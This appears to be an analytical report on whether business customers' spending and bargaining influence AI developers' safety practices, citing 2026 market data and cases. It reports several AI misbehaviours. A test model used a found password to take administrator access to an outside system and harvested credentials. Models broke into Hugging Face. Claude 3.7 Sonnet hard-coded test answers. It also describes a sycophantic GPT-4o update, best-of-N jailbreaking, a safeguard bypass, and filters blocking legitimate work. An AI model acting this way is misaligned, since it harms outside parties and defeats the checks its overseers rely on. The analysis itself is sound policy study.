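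The share could have fallen that far even if few customers left. The four developers' own volume nearly tripled in those six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while the total grew from 7.5 trillion to 58 trillion. They captured about 17% of the growth. The rest went to other models, and much of it was perhaps work that nobody would have paid a frontier developer to do.

Token share is also a poor measure of revenue. Vercel (2026), which runs another routing service, found that open-weight models handled 29% of its customers' tokens in June 2026 but received less than 4% of their spending. Anthropic's models handled 32% of the tokens and received 61% of the spending. A closed developer can therefore lose a large share of tokens but little revenue.

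OpenRouter's users also signed up for a service that makes switching easy. The shift is much smaller among businesses in general. Ramp found that only 3.6% of its customers used routing or model-hosting platforms in August, and some of those customers used the platforms to reach closed models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June, 96.4% of the businesses on such platforms still used OpenAI or Anthropic too. Their median AI bill was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the typical business that pays for AI.

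Fortune (2026) compares tokens to salt and wheat, goods that buyers treat as interchangeable. The comparison fits simple tasks better than difficult ones. Kharazian reports that the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic still accounted for 69.5% of Ramp customers' spending on tokens in October, slightly more than the month before.

Some companies have left. According to Taboga, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Tunguz, in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, describes how Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, further trained an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. On 100 legal tasks, the retrained model fully passed 15%, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Opus, and cost $84 to run instead of $954. Tunguz is an investor and the test was small, but a saving of that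 size would pay for a lot of prompt rewriting.

A company that switches to an open-weight model often loses influence over developers. It may pay a host that had no part in training the model, or run it on its own servers and pay nobody for it. If it has concerns about how the developer tested the model, it has no account with that developer to cancel. The closed developer it left also no longer has a commercial reason to listen to it.

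### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an unusually clear public case of a developer's conduct harming a third party. If business customers leave developers over such conduct, some of OpenAI's customers should have left in the following months.

Ramp's monthly figures, as it first published them, show no such loss.

| Month (2026) | Businesses paying OpenAI | Change in points | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in points |
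|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | −0.1 | 42.4% | +1.4 |
| July | 39.7% | +0.23 | 43.5% | +1.1 |
| August | 39.8% | +0.09 | 43.8% | +0.34 |
| September | 40.6% | +1.12 | 43.8% | +0.25 |
| October | 40.6% | 0 | 44.8% | +1.1 |

The September change doesn't match the August level because Ramp revises its earlier figures. A rise of 1.12 points to 40.6% implies that Ramp had lowered its August figure to about 39.5%. Even with that revision, OpenAI lost at most a fraction of a point in August and gained more than that in September.

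Ramp's measure can detect a large loss of customers. According to Ramp, the share of businesses paying OpenAI fell by 2.9 percentage points in April 2026, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 3.8. The April levels aren't comparable with those in the later series, so only the changes are worth comparing. Publicity from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may have contributed to the shift.

The cancellation rate suggests how large a reaction could go unnoticed in the figures. If OpenAI was still losing about 4% of its business customers a month, it was losing 1.6% of all Ramp's businesses and gaining about as many. If the break-in had doubled cancellations for one month, OpenAI's share would have fallen by another 1.6 percentage points unless sign-ups also jumped. A 25% rise in cancellations would have lowered its share by 0.4 points, a drop that Ramp's revisions to its figures could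 easily obscure.

Other events in the same months could also have hidden a loss. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models, so a customer appalled by OpenAI had no obviously better alternative among the two largest suppliers. Hirschman expected exit to achieve little in such a case. Ramp reports that both developers also cut their prices in August, and its router offered Sol at half price until 18 September. OpenAI's new flagship, Astra, had joined the list of leading models by October. The lower prices or the new model could have brought in enough new customers to replace some who left in protest.

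The measure also counts whether businesses pay, not how much they spend, so it would miss a business that moved 95% of its work to Anthropic in August but kept a few OpenAI subscriptions. The spending figures don't suggest that many did this. According to Kharazian, spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by 2.1% in October and spending on Anthropic's by 0.5%. But these figures cover one month, three months after the event, and leave out customers who buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Companies with annual subscriptions may also not have reached their renewal date.

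The figures are good evidence that customers didn't leave en masse, but a small departure might not show up in them. They also can't show what customers who kept paying said to OpenAI in private.

### What kind of dissatisfaction makes customers leave

Customers switch models when one costs too much for what it offers, but they often stay with the same developer. In August, the most expensive models' share of tokens among Ramp's customers fell from a peak of 53% to 45%, as companies made cheaper models from the same developers their default. When a customer trades down in this way, Anthropic, for example, loses revenue but keeps the customer. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found that each new version of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet model took most of its use from the previous Sonnet and little from rivals.

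Poor service seems to be a weaker reason to leave than one might expect. In spring 2026, Claude's users faced frequent outages, usage limits, and results that disappointed many of them. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* listed these problems among the threats to Anthropic's lead. Anthropic reset its users' limits in April and arranged to get more computing power from SpaceX, and Anthropic's share of businesses kept growing through the summer. Customers had complained loudly about reliability, which affected them directly, and Anthropic acted within weeks, before many had left. This is the best example in these data of how customer pressure is supposed to work.

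New customers also show what buyers look for. The share of Ramp's businesses paying Elon Musk's AI company, which Ramp first listed as xAI and later as SpaceXAI, rose from 4% in July to 6.3% in October. Kharazian attributes the rise to its coding tool and a popular agent. The company grew faster than OpenAI or Anthropic despite having one of the lowest scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The businesses that signed up may not have known about the score, and many probably kept paying OpenAI or Anthropic too.

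Buyers do seem to be put off when a developer is Chinese. Ramp found that businesses paying for AI for the first time still chose American developers, although Chinese models were much cheaper. Taboga points to Chinese laws that oblige companies to cooperate with state intelligence services, wherever their servers are. So a developer's circumstances can deter buyers even when its product performs well. But in this case the data at risk would be the buyers' own, whereas the July break-in harmed Hugging Face.

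## How much bargaining power large customers have

A customer that stays with a developer can still complain or bargain. The developer has more reason to listen if losing the customer would noticeably reduce its revenue, but very few customers spend enough for that.

### What one customer is worth

In October 2026, the median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI. Kharazian reports that the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200, or 625 times as much.

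Anthropic also gets most of its revenue from a small share of its customers. In 2025 two customers, which Anthropic has not named, each supplied 12% of its revenue, according to Reuters. No customer supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together supplied about a quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The research firm Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue in the year to September. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

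Anthropic took in about $33.25 billion in those nine months. A quarter of that, divided equally among its five largest customers, is $1.66 billion each, or about $2.2 billion a year. A business with 100 employees that spends Ramp's median amount on AI pays about $19,600 a year. If a thousand such businesses spent all of that with Anthropic and then left together, Anthropic would lose 0.04% of its revenue. If one of its five largest customers left, it would lose about 5%, as much as 113,000 of the smaller businesses would bring in.

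At $2 million a year, the billing company would be among the roughly 1,900 customers that spend at least $1 million with Anthropic, but it would account for less than 0.005% of Anthropic's revenue.

There are even fewer large sellers than large buyers. Ramp reports that among its businesses, OpenAI and Anthropic remain far ahead of SpaceXAI, and fewer than 1% paid the French developer Mistral in September. A very large customer and a leading developer therefore both have few alternatives, and the terms they agree on should depend on what each would lose if the deal ended.

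### What a threat to leave is worth

Suppose a customer asks for a change and hints that it will leave if the developer refuses. Let *R* be the customer's annual spending, *m* the fraction of *R* that the developer would actually lose if the customer left, and *p* the chance that the customer would leave after a refusal. Refusing costs the developer *pmR* on average, so the developer gains by agreeing if the change costs less than that.

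The fraction *m* is usually below 1, because the developer can sell the freed computing capacity to someone else or buy less of it. Sacra reports that Anthropic's margins fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because of $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. With fewer customers, Anthropic could have done without some of it. But *m* could rise. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that by the end of September Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. If demand falls short of that, Anthropic may find nobody to take the spare capacity.

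If *m* is one half and *p* is 5%, refusing the customer that spends $2.2 billion costs the developer $55 million on average, and refusing the billing company costs it $50,000. If outside checks of new models cost $20 million a year, the developer should agree to them when the large customer asks and refuse when the billing company asks.

Checks can also delay a release, though. If the delays cost a developer of Anthropic's size 1% of its yearly revenue, or about $440 million, it would agree to the checks only if it thought the large customer was at least 42% likely to leave. A discount is much easier to grant because it affects only one customer's bill, while a change to testing or training affects everything the developer sells. Giving this customer 2.5% off would cost the developer $55 million.

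Many customers would also struggle to make the threat believable. In a Zapier poll of 500 US executives, 47% expected their company to stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Zapier sells automation software that works with many suppliers, so it gains when companies worry about relying on one. Even if the true figure is half as high, a developer can doubt many of the threats.

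### What large customers have obtained

The customers whose deals Ramp has heard about mostly got discounts. They could probably have asked for more, since developers want long commitments and customers are reluctant to make them. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). A customer willing to commit for that long could ask, in return, to see safety test results before each release.

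There seems to be no public example of a private customer whose contract required a safety evaluation, allowed it to audit the developer, or changed how the developer trains its models. Most of these contracts are confidential, so some customers may have won such terms. But a developer that had accepted an outside audit would have some reason to advertise it.

The closest example of such bargaining power is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations early or exclusive access to its strongest models. FIS, which makes software for banks, uses this access to test the models against its own systems. It can learn how well a model attacks those systems, but Anthropic decides who takes part. An older version of Anthropic's ordinary terms also required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about whether they were following its usage rules.

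The largest concession on record concerns the 30-day data retention that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026. Microsoft told its employees not to use the model while its lawyers studied the rule, but kept selling Fable 5 to customers, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In an August risk report, Anthropic still defended the rule as essential for catching attacks spread over many requests, though it predicted that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule and that it might lose sales, especially if competitors did not follow.

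OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data logs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system, announced on August 19, that looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI read them. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Under this system, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated monitoring still searches the logs for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons, but the warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic credits more than 100 customers with helping to design the system, including a group of security chiefs at the largest US banks.

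*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a reversal after pushback from customers. That seems right, although Anthropic presents it as a collaboration. The customers wanted a specific change to a safeguard, and they got it soon after a rival offered something similar, which made leaving a more credible threat. Their pressure therefore meets the definition of a governance lever.

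The effect on third parties is less clear. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials to plan an attack, the bank has reason to act on a warning and probably will, but a customer that is misusing the model itself would be the one receiving the warning. Only weeks after calling retention essential, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without it until the new system was ready. Customer pressure therefore led to less monitoring, at least during that period.

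Critics without large contracts have sometimes influenced Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Their complaint drew publicity and was easy for other users to understand.

### Amazon and the June 2026 restrictions

Amazon is a customer of Anthropic, resells Claude, rents computing power to Anthropic and builds rival models. It has also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

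These ties give Amazon ways to hurt Anthropic that an ordinary customer lacks. For example, it could promote its own models ahead of Claude, a risk Anthropic describes in its prospectus. But that would damage Amazon's own investment and endanger a major buyer of its cloud services. Anthropic plans to spend $110 billion with Amazon Web Services, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the commentator Zvi. Amazon's shares give it little direct say because they carry no votes, and under the structure set out in the prospectus, Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

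Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Amazon's researchers found a way around them and told Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other developers' models worried him too.

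On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. It then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the flaws the model had found minor and argued that other public models could find them too. In a signed letter, dozens of security executives also treated the ability as normal for a model that writes secure code. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again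 in late June. It lifted the remaining restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30.

By then Anthropic had made several changes, which it lists in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new filter that in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon reported, though the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. It promised government evaluators earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is.

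No private customer is known to have negotiated changes that reach this far into how a developer tests and releases its models. The episode does not explain all of the promises, since some continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government. But Anthropic would probably not have built that filter in June, or lost its two best models for over two weeks, if nobody had gone to the government.

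It is much less clear that Amazon was using a governance lever. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it threatened to stop buying or selling Claude. Its staff could test the model and the White House would listen to its chief executive, but the compulsion came from the government. If Jassy raised the subject by chance, Amazon could hardly have predicted the result either. The claim that he did so by chance comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted the company to look less calculating.

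Amazon may also not have influenced the outcome alone. A source told Reuters that Jassy was "among" the technology leaders who raised concerns that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*).

Analysts disagree about why Amazon spoke up. Roytburg quotes one who thinks Amazon will often see Anthropic as an enemy, and another who points out that Amazon is behind in building frontier models and so loses little when the leader has a setback. The simpler explanation is that the findings alarmed Amazon, which fits with the fact that it told Anthropic first. Jassy called only two days after the release, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would have responded to a private complaint.

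### What developers can do to their customers

A developer can also refuse to sell. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would end API access for Cursor, a popular coding tool, on November 12. SpaceX had bought Cursor, and OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had a history of breaking contracts, according to Tunguz. SpaceX also builds rival models, so OpenAI had a competitive reason to stop supplying it.

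Cursor could withstand the setback. It reported that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic raised Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day. Having a second supplier protected Cursor from OpenAI, but it also left Cursor more dependent on an allocation that Anthropic controls.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has limited access to its strongest models. It first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small trusted group at the government's request. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the rules for its strongest models apply on every platform that offers them, so a customer can't get around the limits by buying through a cloud company. Even the maker of an open-weight model can set conditions. The Chinese developer Z.ai requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months to pass its security review before they sell access to its flagship, GLM-5.3.

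An integrator also has to worry that its supplier will become its competitor. The billing company's requests contain its coding rules and show how it handles difficult invoices, which is much of what a developer would need to know to build its own billing software. Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether any developer now learns from its customers this way, but they note that OpenAI has already displaced some startups by adding features to ChatGPT.

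In their view, American antitrust law would do little to help the billing company. The law bars a dominant firm from shutting out rivals but generally lets it impose harsh terms on customers, and a developer that started selling billing software would usually be adding competition to that market. European law bars a dominant firm from exploiting its customers, but cases can take years.

This worry can make a customer less willing to complain, especially if it needs the developer's approval to use the best model. Customers also know that Anthropic is still willing to turn buyers away despite its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic expects some of them to respond by bargaining harder. It warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

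A developer can use the same power to keep a safeguard that its customers dislike. Anthropic could have earned more by selling Mythos 5 to anyone who would pay, but it required companies to pass its vetting before they could use the model without the strictest filters.

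## Whether customer demand changes how models are developed

The fourth premise is that developers respond to customers by changing how they build and test models, not only how they sell them. Examples of developers trying to please customers are easy to find, but cases where customers' wishes affected a model's training are harder to find. It is harder still to show that the developer would have acted differently without those wishes.

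### Four routes from a purchase to a model

Customers influence model development most directly through the money they pay. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At that rate, $1.1 million of the billing company's $2 million a year would go to computing and infrastructure, some of it to answer customers' requests and some to train new models. The money comes without instructions, so customers fund the same training run whether they want careful testing or none.

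Anthropic could keep training models for quite a while without revenue from customers. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion from investors and held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted by Zvi. Losing a customer therefore does little to slow its next model directly, though falling sales would make investors less willing to fund the company.

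Developers also learn what to work on from how customers use their models. Even a developer that keeps no copies of customers' requests must count tokens to bill them, so it knows which models each customer chose and when they stopped using them. Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects most of its revenue to keep coming from metered pricing, which it calls "pay-for-intelligence". This gives Anthropic a good reason to train models for work that uses a lot of tokens, such as long coding tasks. Developers can learn almost nothing about demand for safety from this data, because a request to summarise an invoice looks the same whether or not the customer cares about outside checks.

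Feedback and complaints can be much more specific than sales results, because customers can describe a particular fault that engineers can then try to fix through training. Sales results mostly affect prices and decisions about what to release. A developer can change a price quickly, but a change to training usually has to wait for the next model.

### What customer data developers may train on

By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on what business customers send through their APIs. OpenAI has had this policy since 2023, and Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. By contrast, OpenAI may train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy for its consumer plans in 2025.

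Feedback falls under different terms from the data customers send to a model. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, allow it to use any feedback a customer volunteers without owing the customer anything. So a billing company could send millions of invoices without influencing the next model, but one email from its engineers about a recurring mistake might influence it. A business customer that wants to affect training has to send feedback or give the developer permission to use its data.

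User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said the ratings had weakened the part of training that limited flattery. Demand had changed how OpenAI trained the model, but users had only rated the answers they enjoyed, and few would have chosen the result if asked.

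### Which customers a seller listens to

Economic theory gives a reason to expect developers to respond to some customers more than others. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence examined how a seller without competitors chooses the quality of its product. Such a seller pays most attention to the marginal customer, who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. Other customers may value an improvement highly, but if they would pay the same price without it, the seller earns nothing extra from them by making it.

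Suppose a bank would pay up to $9 per million tokens and the billing company up to $6, and both need the same number of tokens. Serving a million tokens costs the developer $2. If the developer charges $9, it sells only to the bank and earns $7. If it charges $6, it sells to both and earns $4 from each, or $8 in total, so it charges $6.

Suppose outside checks would be worth another 90 cents to the bank and nothing to the billing company. If the developer charged $9.90, only the bank would buy, and the developer would earn $7.90, less than the $8 it earns by selling to both at $6. So it keeps the price at $6 and earns nothing extra from the checks. If the checks were instead worth 90 cents to the billing company and nothing to the bank, the developer could charge both $6.90 and earn $1.80 more.

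Let *P*(*x*, *q*) be the price at which the seller can sell *x* units of quality *q*. The seller improves quality until *x* · ∂*P*/∂*q* equals the cost of a small further improvement, where ∂*P*/∂*q* is how much more the buyer of the last unit would pay for that improvement. To maximize the combined benefit to itself and its customers at that level of sales, the seller would have to use the average of ∂*P*/∂*q* over all *x* units instead.

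The developer could avoid this problem by charging the bank separately for the added safety, much as Anthropic charges extra for processing within the United States. That would work for safety features that protect the bank, but not for a safeguard meant to keep the model from helping attackers, because an attacker could buy the version without it.

When two developers compete, each has to worry about losing customers that are close to switching to the other, including the many that already pay both. If those customers mostly compare accuracy and price, as the surveys suggest, competition pushes the developers to improve accuracy and lower prices.

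### What a profit-seeking developer would train

Hao and Merrill (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to language models in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. They ask how large a model a single profit-maximising developer should train, and on how much data. They assume that each potential customer starts paying once the model reaches the minimum quality at which it is useful to them. Quality here means capability, which Hao and Merrill relate to how well the model predicts text.

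Their demand function is *p* = *ωf*(*q*) − *δt*. The price per token, *p*, rises with the model's quality, *q*, and falls as the developer sells more tokens, *t*. The number *ω* sets the overall scale of demand, and *δ* sets how far the price must drop to sell another token. Each improvement in quality raises *f*, but usually by less than the one before, because it tends to win fewer new customers.

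On the cost side, a model with *n* parameters that trains on *d* tokens needs about 6*nd* calculations for its training and 2*n* for each token it later sells. If a dollar buys *E* calculations, profit is

*ωf*(*q*)*t* − *δt*² − (6*nd* + 2*nt*)/*E*.

This formula leaves out safety, which Hao and Merrill had no particular reason to include in a study of the size of training runs. Their model can therefore illustrate a market in which buyers value only capability. If a developer in that market spends money on outside checks, its costs go up and its revenue stays the same.

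Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer spends $2 to serve each million tokens. The customer willing to pay the most would pay $10 per million tokens, and the developer must cut its price by $1 for every extra 1,000 trillion tokens it wants to sell in a year. The developer earns the most by selling 4,000 trillion tokens at $6 per million, which leaves it $16 billion a year after serving costs but before training costs.

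It can spend another $1 billion a year in one of two ways:

| | Larger training run | Outside checks and better security |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Every customer would pay 50 cents more per million tokens | Expected damage to outsiders falls by $5 billion a year |
| Change in the developer's profit, after the $1 billion cost | +$1.06 billion | −$1 billion |
| Gain to customers, after what they pay | +$1.03 billion | 0 |
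| Gain to outsiders | 0 | +$5 billion |
| Total | +$2.09 billion | +$4 billion |

The developer trains the larger model, although the checks would do nearly twice as much good. The checks would pay for themselves only if every customer valued them at about 25 cents per million tokens, which is just 4% of the price. But customers who bear almost none of the damage have little selfish reason to pay even that, and the developer can't charge the outsiders who would benefit.

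In this demand function, an improvement in quality is worth the same to every customer. At any given level of sales, this rules out the problem Spence identified, that the seller ignores customers who would buy anyway. Harm to outsiders is enough on its own to produce the bad choice.

The model may be too simple to describe real developers. Hao and Merrill use estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. But if customers' willingness to pay rises with the logarithm of quality, which Hao and Merrill consider a reasonable default, the amount of compute that is profitable to use for training should grow at most about 4.1-fold a year. The two rates match only if customers value each gain in quality almost as much as the last. Developers may instead be building for customers they expect to have in a few years, or for reasons other than profit.

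According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It may therefore pay for unprofitable checks on its models for reasons other than its customers' preferences.

### A fault that customers could see

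The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from a fault that annoyed buyers and worried safety researchers. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and programmers soon complained that it wrote code to pass their tests without solving the underlying problem. For instance, when asked for code that calculates an invoice total, it might write code that returned the figures the tests expected, which would pass every test but get other invoices wrong.

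Researchers call this reward hacking, and they worry that a model which has learned to satisfy a check instead of doing the job could do the same with a safety check.

When Anthropic released Claude 4 three months later, it reported that the new models were 65% less likely than 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks that invited them. It had worked on the problem during training, so the model itself had changed. Anthropic made the measurement itself, but customers could check the result in their own code.

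It is less certain that customers were the cause. Anthropic had already described the behaviour in the system card released with 3.7 Sonnet, and its researchers had their own reasons to fix it. The complaints probably made the problem a higher priority, but Anthropic would probably have done some of the work without them.

A similar but more serious fault came to light in 2026. During a security test, an early version of one of Anthropic's models kept trying to complete an impossible task. It found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The model then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal data.

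Any company that lets an AI agent work on its own network would want the developer to fix this, so customers and outsiders again have the same interest. Anthropic later published changes it had made to its alignment and security work and planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But the incident happened in Anthropic's own testing and harmed an outsider, so Anthropic had ample reason to act whether or not customers complained. None of these accounts attributes the changes to customers.

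### A model that users wanted back

Consumers got a much quicker response in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's writing and others because they had come to treat it as a friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within about a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5 to make it warmer.

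Users almost certainly caused OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, because the company had meant to retire the model and cited their reaction when it reversed the decision. Restoring GPT-4o required no training, since OpenAI was still selling it through the API. The adjustment to GPT-5 went further because it changed how a current model behaved.

Restoring GPT-4o, as users asked, was not obviously good for them. Even after OpenAI withdrew the April update, critics considered the model too eager to agree with people, which is particularly dangerous for someone with delusions or thoughts of suicide. Most of the users who wanted it back were not in that danger and were simply unhappy to lose a product they liked. OpenAI had to weigh demand that was vocal and easy to measure against harm to a smaller group that was less likely to complain.

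The victory lasted only until February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By OpenAI's count, only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. The customers who won it back were individual subscribers acting in public, so the case is little evidence of what a business could achieve through its account manager.

### Fable's data retention rule

In the clearest case of business influence, customers persuaded Anthropic to soften the 30-day data retention rule it introduced with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule affected only organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, since it already kept other customers' data for a time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode agreements some companies had already negotiated.

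Anthropic wanted the data to catch attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If the safeguards independently stop each version 99% of the time, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of success. Anyone who sees all 300 requests together can recognize the attack. Anthropic also hoped to spot government spying and large extortion campaigns, whose individual requests can look harmless.

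By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

Some large customers supported Anthropic's data retention rule, or at least let the company quote them as supporting it. Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe later praised the rule's replacement too.

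Others had legal reasons to object. According to Anthropic, banks and other regulated businesses must follow rules about who may see legally privileged material or reports on drug safety. Letting another company hold their data would require them to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts.

The rule also led the ARC Prize Foundation to decline to run its verified tests on Fable, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The foundation uses secret questions to measure how well models reason, and Anthropic would have kept those questions. Anthropic had introduced the rule for safety, but it left buyers with less independent evidence about the model.

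Customers' objections changed the safeguard but had no visible effect on training. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, still keeps the data for 30 days, but the customer holds the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the replacement and says that none of its options changes the model's behaviour, price or usage limits.

There is strong evidence that customers caused the change, since Anthropic says it acted on their objections. OpenAI's rival offer probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic must already have been working on its plan, because Bloomberg reported it one day after OpenAI published its own.

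It is much harder to say how many sales Anthropic lost because of the rule. Zvi notes that Anthropic's prospectus discusses the retention problem among the risks to its business, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses turned Fable down because of it. But the government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable for more than two weeks in June. Analysts and investors interviewed for *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) mainly blamed the price and said that older models could handle most of what businesses needed.

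Hammond also says the Trump administration imposed the retention rules, but Anthropic describes them as its own safety measure. The rules took effect three days before the government acted against Fable.

Anthropic's total revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express. The sales it lost because of the rule could still have mattered a great deal if the company had expected to grow faster.

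### Safeguards that block legitimate work

Filters that refuse requests can stop a company's staff from working. David Friedberg, the founder of the agricultural genetics company Ohalo, said on a podcast in June 2026 that his researchers had lost access to Fable for gene-editing work. According to The Monexus (2026), Friedberg received no clear explanation and argued that such restrictions push American companies towards Chinese open-weight models, because American open-weight models are not as good.

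Friedberg has a grievance if the work was harmless, but the case is hard to judge because the episode came out on 13 June, the day after Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone. The Monexus blames the safeguards, and other customers reported similar trouble, but one secondhand account isn't enough to establish why Ohalo lost access.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company complained that safeguards blocked its defensive work. Those safeguards exist partly to prevent attacks like the one it suffered. A defender may need a model to explain how malicious code works, and an attacker might ask for the same explanation.

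Even an accurate filter produces many complaints. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and the filter stops 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests for each attack it stops. The customers who sent those requests will notice, but the people protected from the attack won't know it was stopped. A developer that judged the filter by customer complaints would remove it, even if the attack would have done far more damage than the 1,000 interruptions.

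Customer complaints can still improve safety if the developer responds by making the filter more accurate. The developer can also sell a less restricted version to vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. A biologist or security team that gains access to Mythos gets the same trained model that Fable uses, with different restrictions.

Friedberg and Hugging Face both complained about filters, but neither is known to have gotten one changed. In the best-documented change that summer, Anthropic added a stricter hacking filter to satisfy the government, whose order to withdraw the product mattered more than customers' irritation.

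### What happened when customers bought less Fable

Price produced a broader response than any of these complaints did. In its first month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp. Those figures imply that a Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. OpenAI's flagship, Sol, which cost about half as much as Fable, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on its models.

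The businesses in that sample are more technical than Ramp's customers in general, so Ramp thinks actual use of Fable was probably even lower. Hammond reports that Fable's share of spending was still about 11% in late August, and that businesses were already spending more on Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in late July.

Developers had heard companies' complaint about cost before they saw those figures. In early June, Altman called the concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far," according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices two months later.

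A price cut is fairly cheap for Anthropic to try. In November, it lowered Fable's price by a fifth. If Fable brings in 11.4% of what customers spend on Anthropic's models, that cut costs 2.3% of that spending, and a 25% rise in Fable's use would make up the lost revenue. A price cut also doesn't require Anthropic to delay a release or persuade its researchers to change anything.

Customer pressure over cost is more likely to have caused these price cuts than customer demand for safety is to have caused any change to training. Customers said they were spending too much and bought accordingly, and developers lowered their prices. Customers were probably not the only cause, though.

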